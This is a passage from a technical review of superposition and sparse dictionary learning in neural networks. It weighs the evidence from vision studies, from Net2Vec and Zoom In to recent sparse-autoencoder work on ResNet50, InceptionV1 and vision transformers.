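Current tests evidently do not show that a dictionary contains the network's own features. But the baseline with movable directions, which matched full training most closely on interpretability, could still learn a good deal about those features. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but one that starts perpendicular to a feature can move until it overlaps with that feature by 0.6 and still meet this restriction. By comparison, a random direction in the layers used from Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, typically overlaps with a given feature by only about 0.02, because those layers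 have 2,304 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions, even when premise 1 is true by construction.

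### Comparison with simpler methods

A dictionary should also be useful for tasks such as steering, in which researchers change a network's activations, for instance by adding a direction, to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the comparison had underrated the method. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the latents, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of additional weights.

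This suggests that the earlier failure came partly from choosing the wrong latents when the dictionary contained better ones. But supervised selection gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no labels. Someone who already has examples of a concept can learn a vector for it directly, as in TCAV. Steering towards an already named concept also doesn't test the most valuable use of a dictionary, which is finding features nobody thought to label.

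### Are features single directions?

The case for dictionaries also depends on premise 1, which has critics. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, scaled the activations of one GoogLeNet layer up without changing their direction and found that the predicted class could change, in one case from cougar to cheetah. In a purely linear network, scaling would change only the strength of the prediction. A ReLU has a threshold, so scaling can switch later units on or off. Similarly, in the toy model's pentagon, a feature at strength 1 produces an output of 0.69, but at strength 0.3 it produces nothing.

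Black and colleagues proposed describing a network by regions of activation space where each later unit stays either on or off, so that the rest of the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. They acknowledged that these regions are much harder to reason about than directions, and that some directions have a clear meaning within the normal range of activations.

A feature may also need more than one dimension. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that recent work has found interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction, although sparse coding can still help find them. Suppose a network represented the time of day as a position on a circle. A dictionary of single directions would need several latents to cover the circle, perhaps one for morning and one for evening, and a larger dictionary would divide it more finely. The number of latents would then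 depend on the size of the dictionary rather than the number of features in the network.

### Do different dictionaries agree?

If a layer contains a fixed set of features, dictionaries of different sizes should agree on many of them. Earlier work seemed to contradict this, because autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights learned different features, and broad features in small dictionaries split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. An autoencoder will return a dictionary for any activations, even if sparse features did not generate them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) develops a theory of what optimal dictionaries represent in that case.

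Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the variation is compatible with a fixed set. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features, and that all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. Under further conditions, a dictionary too small for all the features should still recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones.

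They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some broad features that had split in medium-sized dictionaries reappeared in the largest.

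The 70% match rate is considerable evidence that features are stable, and it shows that dictionary size explains much of the apparent instability. But 30% of the features in a fairly small dictionary still have no consistent match, and the theory requires researchers to choose the right level of sparsity. Agreement between dictionaries may also reflect sparse structure in the activations, which the random transformers showed can exist without training. Repeating the comparison on a randomly initialised model would show how much of the agreement comes from training.

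## Statements before 2022 that concepts outnumber units

Four years before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, vision researchers pointed out that concepts outnumber units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. They inferred that the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of channels, however well a few single channels match a concept.

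In their experiments, they tested 1,189 Broden concepts, while AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 units. If each unit encoded exactly one concept, 933 concepts would have no unit.

The 1,189 concepts are the ones people chose to label, which may differ from the ones the network encodes. The network's task gives a firmer count, because the network has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using what passes through conv5. The argument that concepts outnumber units therefore holds for conv5 with either list. It does not hold for AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers, which have 4,096 units each, enough for one per concept.

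### Concepts built from shared factors

A layer with 256 units cannot give each of 1,189 concepts its own unit, but this does not show that the layer has more features than dimensions, because the concepts could be combinations of a smaller set of factors. For example, eleven yes-or-no factors have 2,048 possible combinations, enough to give each concept its own pattern. Eleven would be too few in practice, since one spot in a photograph can be "black", "leg" and "cat" at once, but 256 factors could still be enough.

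Counting concept vectors doesn't show whether a code uses superposition either. Elhage and colleagues describe a distributed code without superposition that has four shape units and four colour units. A read-out for "red triangle" can add the "red" and "triangle" units and fire when the sum exceeds 1.5. There are 16 such read-outs in eight dimensions, and any two that share a shape or a colour have a cosine of 0.5. Someone who looked only at these vectors would find twice as many directions as dimensions, many of them overlapping, even though eight perpendicular features account for every activation vector exactly.

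In such a code, the read-out for "red triangle" also fires when a red square and a blue triangle appear together. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Convolutional layers reduce it by computing separate values for each position.

The vectors that Fong and Vedaldi learned look more like combinations of shared factors than like independent features. The vector for "dog" has a cosine of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse", and "wheel" has a cosine of 0.86 with "bicycle". Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude, and features packed to interfere as little as possible would also have small cosines. However, some of the similarity may come from the read-outs, because dogs and cats appear in front of similar backgrounds and separating either animal from its background may take similar weights.

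The vector arithmetic provides less support. The concept nearest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", as expected if concepts were sums of factors. But the cosine was only 0.17, and the best match among 682 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically reach about 0.2. Since the match is no closer than chance would typically produce, the only evidence is that "sky" is a sensible answer.

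The argument also leaves out how many concepts are present at once. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that predates these networks, shows why this matters. As Elhage and colleagues explain, under suitable conditions one can recover a list of n values, of which at most k are non-zero, from m weighted sums if and only if m is at least on the order of

k log(n/k).

With n = 1,189 and natural logarithms, this comes to about 27 units if five concepts are present at once and about 248 if 100 are. These figures ignore a constant factor, so the real requirement could be several times larger. Still, 256 units could in principle carry 1,189 independent concepts if few of them occur together. Fong and Vedaldi argue from the fact that concepts outnumber units, but they don't include this condition.

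### Units that respond to unrelated things

By then, other researchers had found units that seemed to combine unrelated concepts. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) wanted to see all the kinds of image that activate each hidden unit in an AlexNet-type classifier. They took the 1,000 validation images that activated a unit most and grouped them by their activation vectors. For each group, they averaged 15 images near the centre, then adjusted the average's pixels to increase the unit's activation. This produced a separate picture for each kind of image.

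In the first two convolutional layers, the pictures for each unit were much alike. From the third layer on they varied more, at first in pose and colour and later in the number and type of objects. In the hidden fully connected layers, many units appeared to blend very different things, which Nguyen and colleagues believed was a new finding. One unit's picture combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated the unit most strongly also included whales and sharks.

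This unit may still have a single meaning, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest is "something underwater", an abstract concept that would help to recognise many classes. They also consider that their grouping may have failed to separate the turtles from the divers, or that the unit may really represent a mixture of concepts. Two other visualisation methods did not settle which explanation is right. Nguyen and colleagues hand-picked the published hidden units to show variety, so the pictures cannot be used to estimate how common such mixtures are.

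The unit for cats and cars in *Feature Visualization* is harder to explain by a shared theme. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a GoogLeNet unit of this kind, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that it does not detect a subtle property that all three share, because synthetic images that activate it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate elements. This argument still depends on interpreting pictures, but the synthetic images allow a more specific interpretation than a list of top-activating images would.

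*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, also defined the terms "polysemantic" and "superposition". Nguyen and colleagues had called a unit "multifaceted" if it responded to different types of image, such as green peppers and red ones. In their glossary, which they describe as a mixture of new and uncommon terms, Olah and colleagues define a polysemantic feature as a special case of a multifaceted one that responds to several unrelated things. A unit that detects dog heads in any pose is multifaceted but not polysemantic. The same article introduces "superposition" as a name for spreading a feature over units that mainly do something else.

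*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a later essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a different history. It traces the modern discussion of polysemantic units to observations inside networks, beginning with Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. It then lists Nguyen and colleagues, a 2020 study by Mu and Andreas, and the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened. Including the 2013 work stretches the term "polysemantic" somewhat, because Szegedy and colleagues claimed that units were no easier to interpret than random directions, which could be true even if every unit had one clear meaning.

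### Why a network would spread a feature

Olah and colleagues based their explanation of why polysemantic units form on the weights between two layers of GoogLeNet. A unit in the earlier layer detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit in that layer detects cars as purely.

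They take this as evidence against the simple explanation that the network could not separate cars from dogs, because it already had a separate car unit before it mixed the car feature into other units. They explain the mixing as a way to use fewer units, which leaves more for important tasks. If cars and dogs do not occur together, a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately. In a footnote, they add that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions.

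*Zoom In* comes much closer than Net2Vec to the 2022 argument. It treats features as directions, attributes sharing to a shortage of units, and requires that features sharing units seldom occur together. It does not say how rare these features must be or how a nonlinearity would remove interference.

The car example also does not prove superposition, because a feature can spread over other features' units even when the layer has room for all of them. Suppose a layer with two units represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is polysemantic because it responds to both. A dog at strength 2 and a car at strength 5 together produce the activation vector (5, 4). Dividing the second value by 0.8 recovers the car's strength of 5, and subtracting 0.75 times the second value from the first recovers the dog's strength of 2, so both features can be present at once without error.

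Elhage and colleagues later separated the two cases with a test: a linear representation has superposition when WᵀW is not invertible, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. WᵀW is invertible for the dog and the car, but not for any three features in two dimensions. Applying the test to GoogLeNet would require a list of all the features in the layer, and Olah and colleagues had traced only some of them.

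*Zoom In* also explains why polysemantic units matter for reading a network's weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped either to train networks without such units or to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features. Unfolding resembles what dictionary learning later attempted, but Olah and colleagues proposed no method for it.

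### Word senses as sums of directions

Language researchers had stated the missing ideas more directly. In their revised web edition, Elhage and colleagues name Arora and colleagues (2016) as the earliest reference they know to superposition in artificial neural networks. That paper concerned words with several meanings, such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment but has only one vector in a word-vector model. Arora and colleagues proposed that this vector may be a superposition, or weighted sum, of separate vectors for the two senses. They extended the idea to a large set of directions, called "atoms of discourse", and described each word vector as a sparse sum of them. According to Elhage and colleagues, Goh then generalised the idea to other kinds of embedding vector and explored it in more detail.

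Arora and colleagues' proposal goes further than Net2Vec's argument because it specifies how concepts combine and requires that only a few combine at a time. A sparse autoencoder makes the same assumptions about an activation vector.

Sparsity means different things for word vectors and vision networks. A word's vector is the same every time the word occurs, so the vector for "bat" contains both senses even in a sentence about cricket. It is sparse if the word has few senses. The activation vector in a vision network's layer changes with every image, and sparsity there means that each image contains few of the possible features. Arora and colleagues' proposal supplies the mathematical description that the vision studies lacked, but because of this difference it does not show that vision layers use superposition.

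### What *Toy Models of Superposition* credits

Elhage and colleagues state early in their article that feature superposition is not a new idea. They connect it with compressed sensing and with theories of distributed and population codes in neuroscience. In the first edition, they credit the hypothesis itself to *Zoom In* and an earlier article on language models from their own group. The table shows how that edition uses the main vision studies in its reference list.

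| Vision study | What the 2022 article cites it for |
|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | Interpretable units in convolutional networks |
| *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* | Interpretable units in image-generating networks |
| *Convergent Learning* | Similar units in separately trained networks |
| *Feature Visualization* | Polysemantic units |
| *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* | Scepticism about interpretable units |
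| *Zoom In* | The superposition hypothesis, and similar units across networks |

As another example of scepticism, Elhage and colleagues cite a study by Donnelly and Roegiest of a unit that seemed to track sentiment in text. They describe several detailed studies of a few units, especially the work on curve detectors in GoogLeNet, as a response to such doubts. *Zoom In* had outlined seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors. For one of these, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand and obtained responses much like those of the trained units.

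Most of the cited studies deal with single units. Neither the first edition's reference list nor *Zoom In* includes Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 comparison with random directions, Agrawal and colleagues' counts, Net2Vec or TCAV. Of the vision studies, these four examined combinations of units most directly, and the read-outs among them would have supported the premise that features are directions better than examples of interpretable units do.

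Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both TCAV and *Toy Models of Superposition*, so the gaps in the references do not imply that the group was unaware of this work. The omitted studies would not have established superposition, since all of them are compatible with 256 or fewer underlying features in conv5. But a reader who followed only the references would not learn that vision researchers had already measured how many units it takes to read a concept.

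### Was it a rediscovery?

The revised edition is evidence that Elhage and colleagues developed part of their argument without knowing about some of the earlier work. In the first edition, they traced the idea of feature superposition to the puzzle of polysemantic units and did not cite Arora and colleagues. In the revised edition, they put Arora and colleagues' work first and thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing them to related work they had missed. They also describe an older hypothesis, that the combined activity of other units resolves what a polysemantic unit means. This is essentially the distributed code studied by Agrawal and colleagues and in Net2Vec.

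The overlap with research on disentanglement is harder to judge. Its researchers train networks, mostly generative ones, so that each coordinate of a layer corresponds to one factor of variation, such as lighting or rotation. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that resolving polysemantic units is essentially the problem this literature studies, although it tended to focus on known features in generative models.

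Elhage and colleagues distinguish superposition from disentanglement more sharply. Disentanglement researchers start with layers whose axes are arbitrary and try to make those axes meaningful. The superposition hypothesis is meant to explain why units remain polysemantic even where the architecture already favours the unit axes. Disentanglement researchers also often assume a small number of important factors, whereas superposition involves a great many rare ones.

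"Toy Models of Superposition" distinguishes itself from the neuroscience its authors had read by considering how often features occur together. A network that only has to represent one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, while one that may have to represent every item at once can avoid interference only by having no superposition. The paper claims less than the general idea as new. It says its authors know of no earlier unambiguous demonstration that feature superposition occurs in a neural network, and its own demonstration uses toy models whose features they chose themselves.

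Researchers still drew on the vision studies to explain their work when they applied the method to language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. In the abstract, they describe the work as following earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. For a general audience, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* illustrates how one unit can respond to unrelated things with a language-model unit active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and with the vision unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

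## Sparse dictionaries applied to vision networks

To tell superposition from a rotated code, researchers have to find out whether a layer needs more directions than it has dimensions. Since 2023, researchers have fitted sparse dictionaries to vision networks, including some of the architectures from the earlier studies. Several of these newer studies compared the resulting directions with single units, but few varied the number of directions to see how many a layer needs.

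A large dictionary is not by itself evidence of superposition, because a sparse autoencoder can also lower its loss by adding directions for common combinations of features. Suppose a layer has only two features, "dog" and "striped", on perpendicular directions, and a striped dog activates them at strengths 4 and 3. With one latent for each feature, the sparsity penalty is 7λ. The activation vector has length 5, so a single latent in the same direction reduces the penalty to 5λ. If striped dogs are common enough, an autoencoder with room for a third direction will tend to add this one. It will then have more directions than the layer has dimensions, even though the layer has no superposition. The extra directions are evidence of superposition only if they represent properties that vary independently, rather than combinations of the others.

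### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the clustering and factorisation methods of the previous years solve the same problem under different constraints. Each approximates a table of activation vectors A by

A ≈ UVᵀ,

where the columns of V are the directions and each row of U lists their strengths for one image. K-means allows only one direction per image, principal component analysis requires perpendicular directions, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many strengths are non-zero. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this view to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then classify from those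 predictions.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, fitting a separate dictionary to each of ten ImageNet classes. To measure instability, they refitted each dictionary on different subsets of the images and checked how far the directions had moved. The table gives the results for ResNet50.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths that are zero | Instability |
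|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

The order was the same in all three networks. Principal components reconstructed best, as theory guarantees, but were by far the least stable. This instability does not count against a rotated code, because principal component analysis picks axes by how much the activations vary along them and so cannot recover the right axes when several features vary equally.

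The comparison included neither units nor sparse autoencoders, and nobody rated the directions in it. It also doesn't establish how many directions a layer needs. Fel and colleagues note that the dictionaries for all classes combined usually have more directions than the layer has dimensions, and they consider such dictionaries serious candidates for dealing with superposition. In the table, k-means evidently used 20 clusters per class. That would make 20,000 clusters for all of ImageNet, while this layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 units. But separate fits may find the same concept many times, such as grass for cows, sheep and golf balls, as with Wang and colleagues' vehicles.

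### Clusters and units in a ResNet50

Klindt and colleagues compared more methods against units than any other study discussed here. They averaged each unit's map in their ResNet50 layer over all positions, which gave 256 numbers per image, and then looked for directions with k-means, principal components, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for axes along which the activations vary independently and returns at most one per dimension, so it is a natural method for undoing a rotation. They scored the results with their automatic index of how alike a direction's top images look.

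K-means scored highest, and the sparse autoencoder scored below it but above the units. K-means did as well with 128 clusters as with 256 or 512. Because 128 directions, half the layer's 256 dimensions, were enough for the whole gain over units, this experiment gives no reason to think that the layer needs more than 256 directions. It does not rule this out, because the index measures how coherent each direction's top images are, not how much of the layer's content the directions cover.

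The index also suits k-means particularly well because images with similar activation vectors tend to look alike. This probably explains why untrained copies of the network showed a similar gap. Training did change what the directions captured. In the untrained network, colour was a good predictor of which images activated a unit or cluster, but after training the class label was a better one.

Klindt and colleagues also divided the units at the median of the index and clustered the activations of each half separately. Clusters from the two halves scored about equally, and both sets scored higher than the individual units. Units that are hard to interpret individually can therefore be as useful together as units that are easy to interpret, so there is good reason not to discard them.

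Another of their results favours single units. Units that tended to be active while the rest of the layer was inactive had more coherent top images. They connect this with the ReLU. When only one coordinate of an activation vector is positive, the ReLU sets the others to zero, so the vector lies exactly on that unit's axis and the unit alone represents the image.

### The same comparison in brains

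Klindt and colleagues applied the method to three sets of brain recordings. One covered 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques that looked at 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. Another covered 159 neurons in a macaque face area and 2,100 pictures of faces. In both, clusters were better than single neurons at predicting which pictures would cause a strong response, according to the automatic measures. The team that recorded the face-area neurons had concluded that single neurons encode separate factors of a face, but Klindt and colleagues found that the clusters matched such factors better than single neurons did.

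The remaining recordings were brain scans of eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The units are voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Clusters were more consistent than voxels between people and between scanning sessions. Noise may explain part of this difference, since a cluster direction is a weighted sum over many voxels, which averages out some of the random variation in each.

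Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition too. The recordings cannot show this, because they cover a tiny sample of the neurons in each area. Finding more features than recorded neurons would not be evidence that the area itself has more features than neurons.

### People compare units with dictionary directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) relied on human judgments rather than an index. In the usual rating task, 481 participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a dictionary direction, then chose which of two new images matched them. The experiments used ResNet50 and VGG16, both from the period of the original dispute, with 80 units from each network spread over many layers.

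For each unit, the researchers collected the 300 images that activated it most, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to fit a dictionary of ten directions to the activations of the unit's layer on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, so each unit had one counterpart. Across three experiments, participants recognised the pattern more reliably for the dictionary directions than for the units, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

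This is the best evidence here that people find suitable mixtures easier to interpret than single units. However, the selection gave dictionaries some help, because each chosen direction was the most prominent of ten, while the unit compared with it was not selected this way. The experiments also did not include random directions or principal components, so they do not show how much of the advantage comes from NMF in particular. The same group later found that participants could guess by elimination in this task, although that would distort the comparison only if elimination were easier for one kind of direction.

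Ten directions are far fewer than the layers have dimensions, so the result would be just as likely under a rotated code. Colin and colleagues nevertheless describe ResNet50 as having more superposition than VGG16, because its dictionary directions were less closely aligned with units. Their measure for a direction d over p units is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. It equals 1 for a direction that uses a single unit and 0 for one that uses all units equally. A direction with a weight of 0.5 on each of four units out of 256 scores (16 − 2)/15, or 0.93.

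The alignment score measures how many units a direction uses, but not whether the features outnumber the dimensions. In the rotated two-unit code for "dog" and "striped", both directions score 0 although there is no superposition. Alignment still affects comparisons between networks. The two networks looked about equally interpretable when units were the basis, but ResNet50 looked more interpretable when dictionaries were used. Comparing networks by their units can therefore underrate one whose features don't align with its units.

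Colin and colleagues cite a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that most vision networks have a substantial number of interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have. An average over all units may therefore obscure many that are interpretable without a dictionary.

### The missing curve detectors

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, was a natural place to try sparse autoencoders because researchers already knew many of its units well. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many directions as units. Each curve detector unit responds to curves of a certain orientation, but it was well documented that some orientations had no such unit.

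Gorton drew synthetic curves of many orientations and radii and measured how strongly each unit and each dictionary feature responded. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to orientations between those the known units covered. This test relies less on the viewer's interpretation than a row of photographs does. For other features, Gorton looked at images from ten bands of activation, from weakest to strongest, to avoid being misled by the top examples.

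The new curve detectors show that units alone gave an incomplete picture of the layer. Whether they are evidence of superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose one unit's responses to curves at 0, 22 and 45 degrees are 1, 0.6 and 0.1, and its neighbour's are 0.1, 0.6 and 1. Their sum is 1.1 at 0 and 45 degrees but 1.2 at 22 degrees, so it peaks at the orientation that has no unit of its own. If every orientation is a feature, this layer represents three features in two dimensions, which is superposition. If orientation is a single quantity that varies continuously, the third direction is just another point on a scale, and a larger dictionary would find more such points.

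A unit that responds to two kinds of curve with very different orientations provides a clearer example. Earlier researchers had suspected that it was polysemantic. The autoencoder mostly split it into three features, one for each kind of curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the shared feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. The shared feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This is expected if the curves are separate features that share a unit. But two features can share a unit in a rotated code too, and a heavier penalty favours a sparser description, which may not be the one the network uses.

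Gorton presents these as early examples and does not claim to have tested for a trend. Nobody else rated the features, and Gorton did not compare them with features from an untrained network, with principal components, or with a dictionary limited to one direction per unit.

Some GoogLeNet layers consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton had trained autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay within one. In a follow-up experiment, an autoencoder covered a whole layer, and no feature lay entirely on the branch known for its curve detectors. The most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features that spread across layers. Studies that look for a concept within one branch or layer, as nearly all the earlier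 ones did, may therefore miss part of it.

### Why vision transformers are a different case

Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and keep an activation vector for each patch. Each block computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. No ReLU acts on this total, so, as with word vectors, rotating the stream and the surrounding weights together would not change the network's output, apart from the effect of the normalisation steps. ResNet50 also keeps a running total, but it applies a ReLU after each addition.

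There is therefore less reason to expect units in the residual stream to match concepts than units in AlexNet's conv5. If a dictionary matches concepts better than residual-stream units do, that is only weak evidence about the older networks. The newer networks are often trained for different goals as well. CLIP and SigLIP are trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained on images without labels.

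Many researchers now assume that vision networks use superposition. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that CLIP's image encoder is organised along interpretable directions, which sparse features can recover. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) explicitly lists superposition as an assumption, and calls it testable but not provable in general. It also acknowledges that some prominent features may have their own neurons, since certain brain cells, such as those selective for faces, have strikingly similar tuning across individuals and species.

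### Do separate training runs find the same features?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tested whether separately trained dictionaries agree for vision networks, a question that also arises for language models. For each of six vision transformers, they trained two autoencoders from different random starting weights, with ten times as many directions as dimensions. They counted a feature as stable if the other dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5. This standard is lenient, since the two directions can be almost 60 degrees apart, but random directions would rarely meet it. Among 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.14.

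People also judged the features. Each participant saw images that activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new photograph. Clicking at random would score 0.5, and always clicking where the feature was most active would score 1.

| Network | Stable features | Median click score, all features | Stable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
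| ViT-B (trained with labels) | 80.4% | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| ViT-S (trained with labels) | 64.6% | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 0.797 | 0.764 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 0.710 | 0.698 |

People could locate the features of every network well above chance, which is evidence that the dictionaries contain directions with a recognisable meaning. But features that appeared in only one of two runs were about as easy to locate as the rest, and the network with the most stable dictionary, DINOv2, had the lowest score. A direction can evidently make sense to people even if it would not appear in another training run.

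This has two possible explanations. The network may have more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different subset of the real ones. Alternatively, many dictionaries may describe the activations equally well, without any of them matching the features the network uses. Comparing dictionaries of several sizes, as Peng and colleagues did for text, would help distinguish between these explanations.

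### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether the usual measures of interpretability agree. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image collections. They adapted the automatic feature scoring used for language models by first having a model describe each image patch in words. A language model then explained a feature from these descriptions and used its explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten further images. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

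They also computed the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, which is based on the similarity between the images that activate a feature. The table gives both scores, averaged over the nine combinations of network and image collection. "Matching pursuit" autoencoders choose their active directions one at a time, selecting each to account for what the previous ones did not.

| Autoencoder | Share of latents active | Explanation score | Monosemanticity score |
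|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Matching pursuit ranked first on one score and last on the other. Across all the dictionaries, the two scores were not clearly correlated, and good reconstruction predicted neither. Whether dictionary features appear more interpretable than units can therefore depend on which score researchers choose.

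A small survey gives limited support for the explanation score. With 16 people and two features, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). A low score can also mean that the descriptions left out what mattered in the patch. The very low monosemanticity scores may be partly due to the use of patches, since Pach and colleagues obtained values of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 with autoencoders trained on whole images.

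Half of the latents in the standard autoencoders were active at once, and a fifth of those in the TopK ones. The autoencoders in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* allowed only 38 active latents out of 7,680, or 0.5%, for most of the networks. Superposition works only if few features are active together, so the poor scores of the denser dictionaries are weak evidence against it. Each of the sparser dictionaries, TopK and matching-pursuit, had at least two directions with a cosine of about 0.75 or more, and in some two directions were practically identical. None of the dictionaries was both very sparse and close to perpendicular, the combination that the superposition argument predicts. But a single pair of near-duplicates is enough to produce such a high cosine, so this result does not show how many of the directions are redundant.

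Neither transformer study compared dictionary features with units, and neither tested untrained networks or dictionaries with only one direction per dimension. For ViT-B, the obvious comparison is to have people judge a dictionary of 768 directions in the same way. If its features scored as well and covered the same content, the larger dictionary's other 6,912 directions would be unnecessary.
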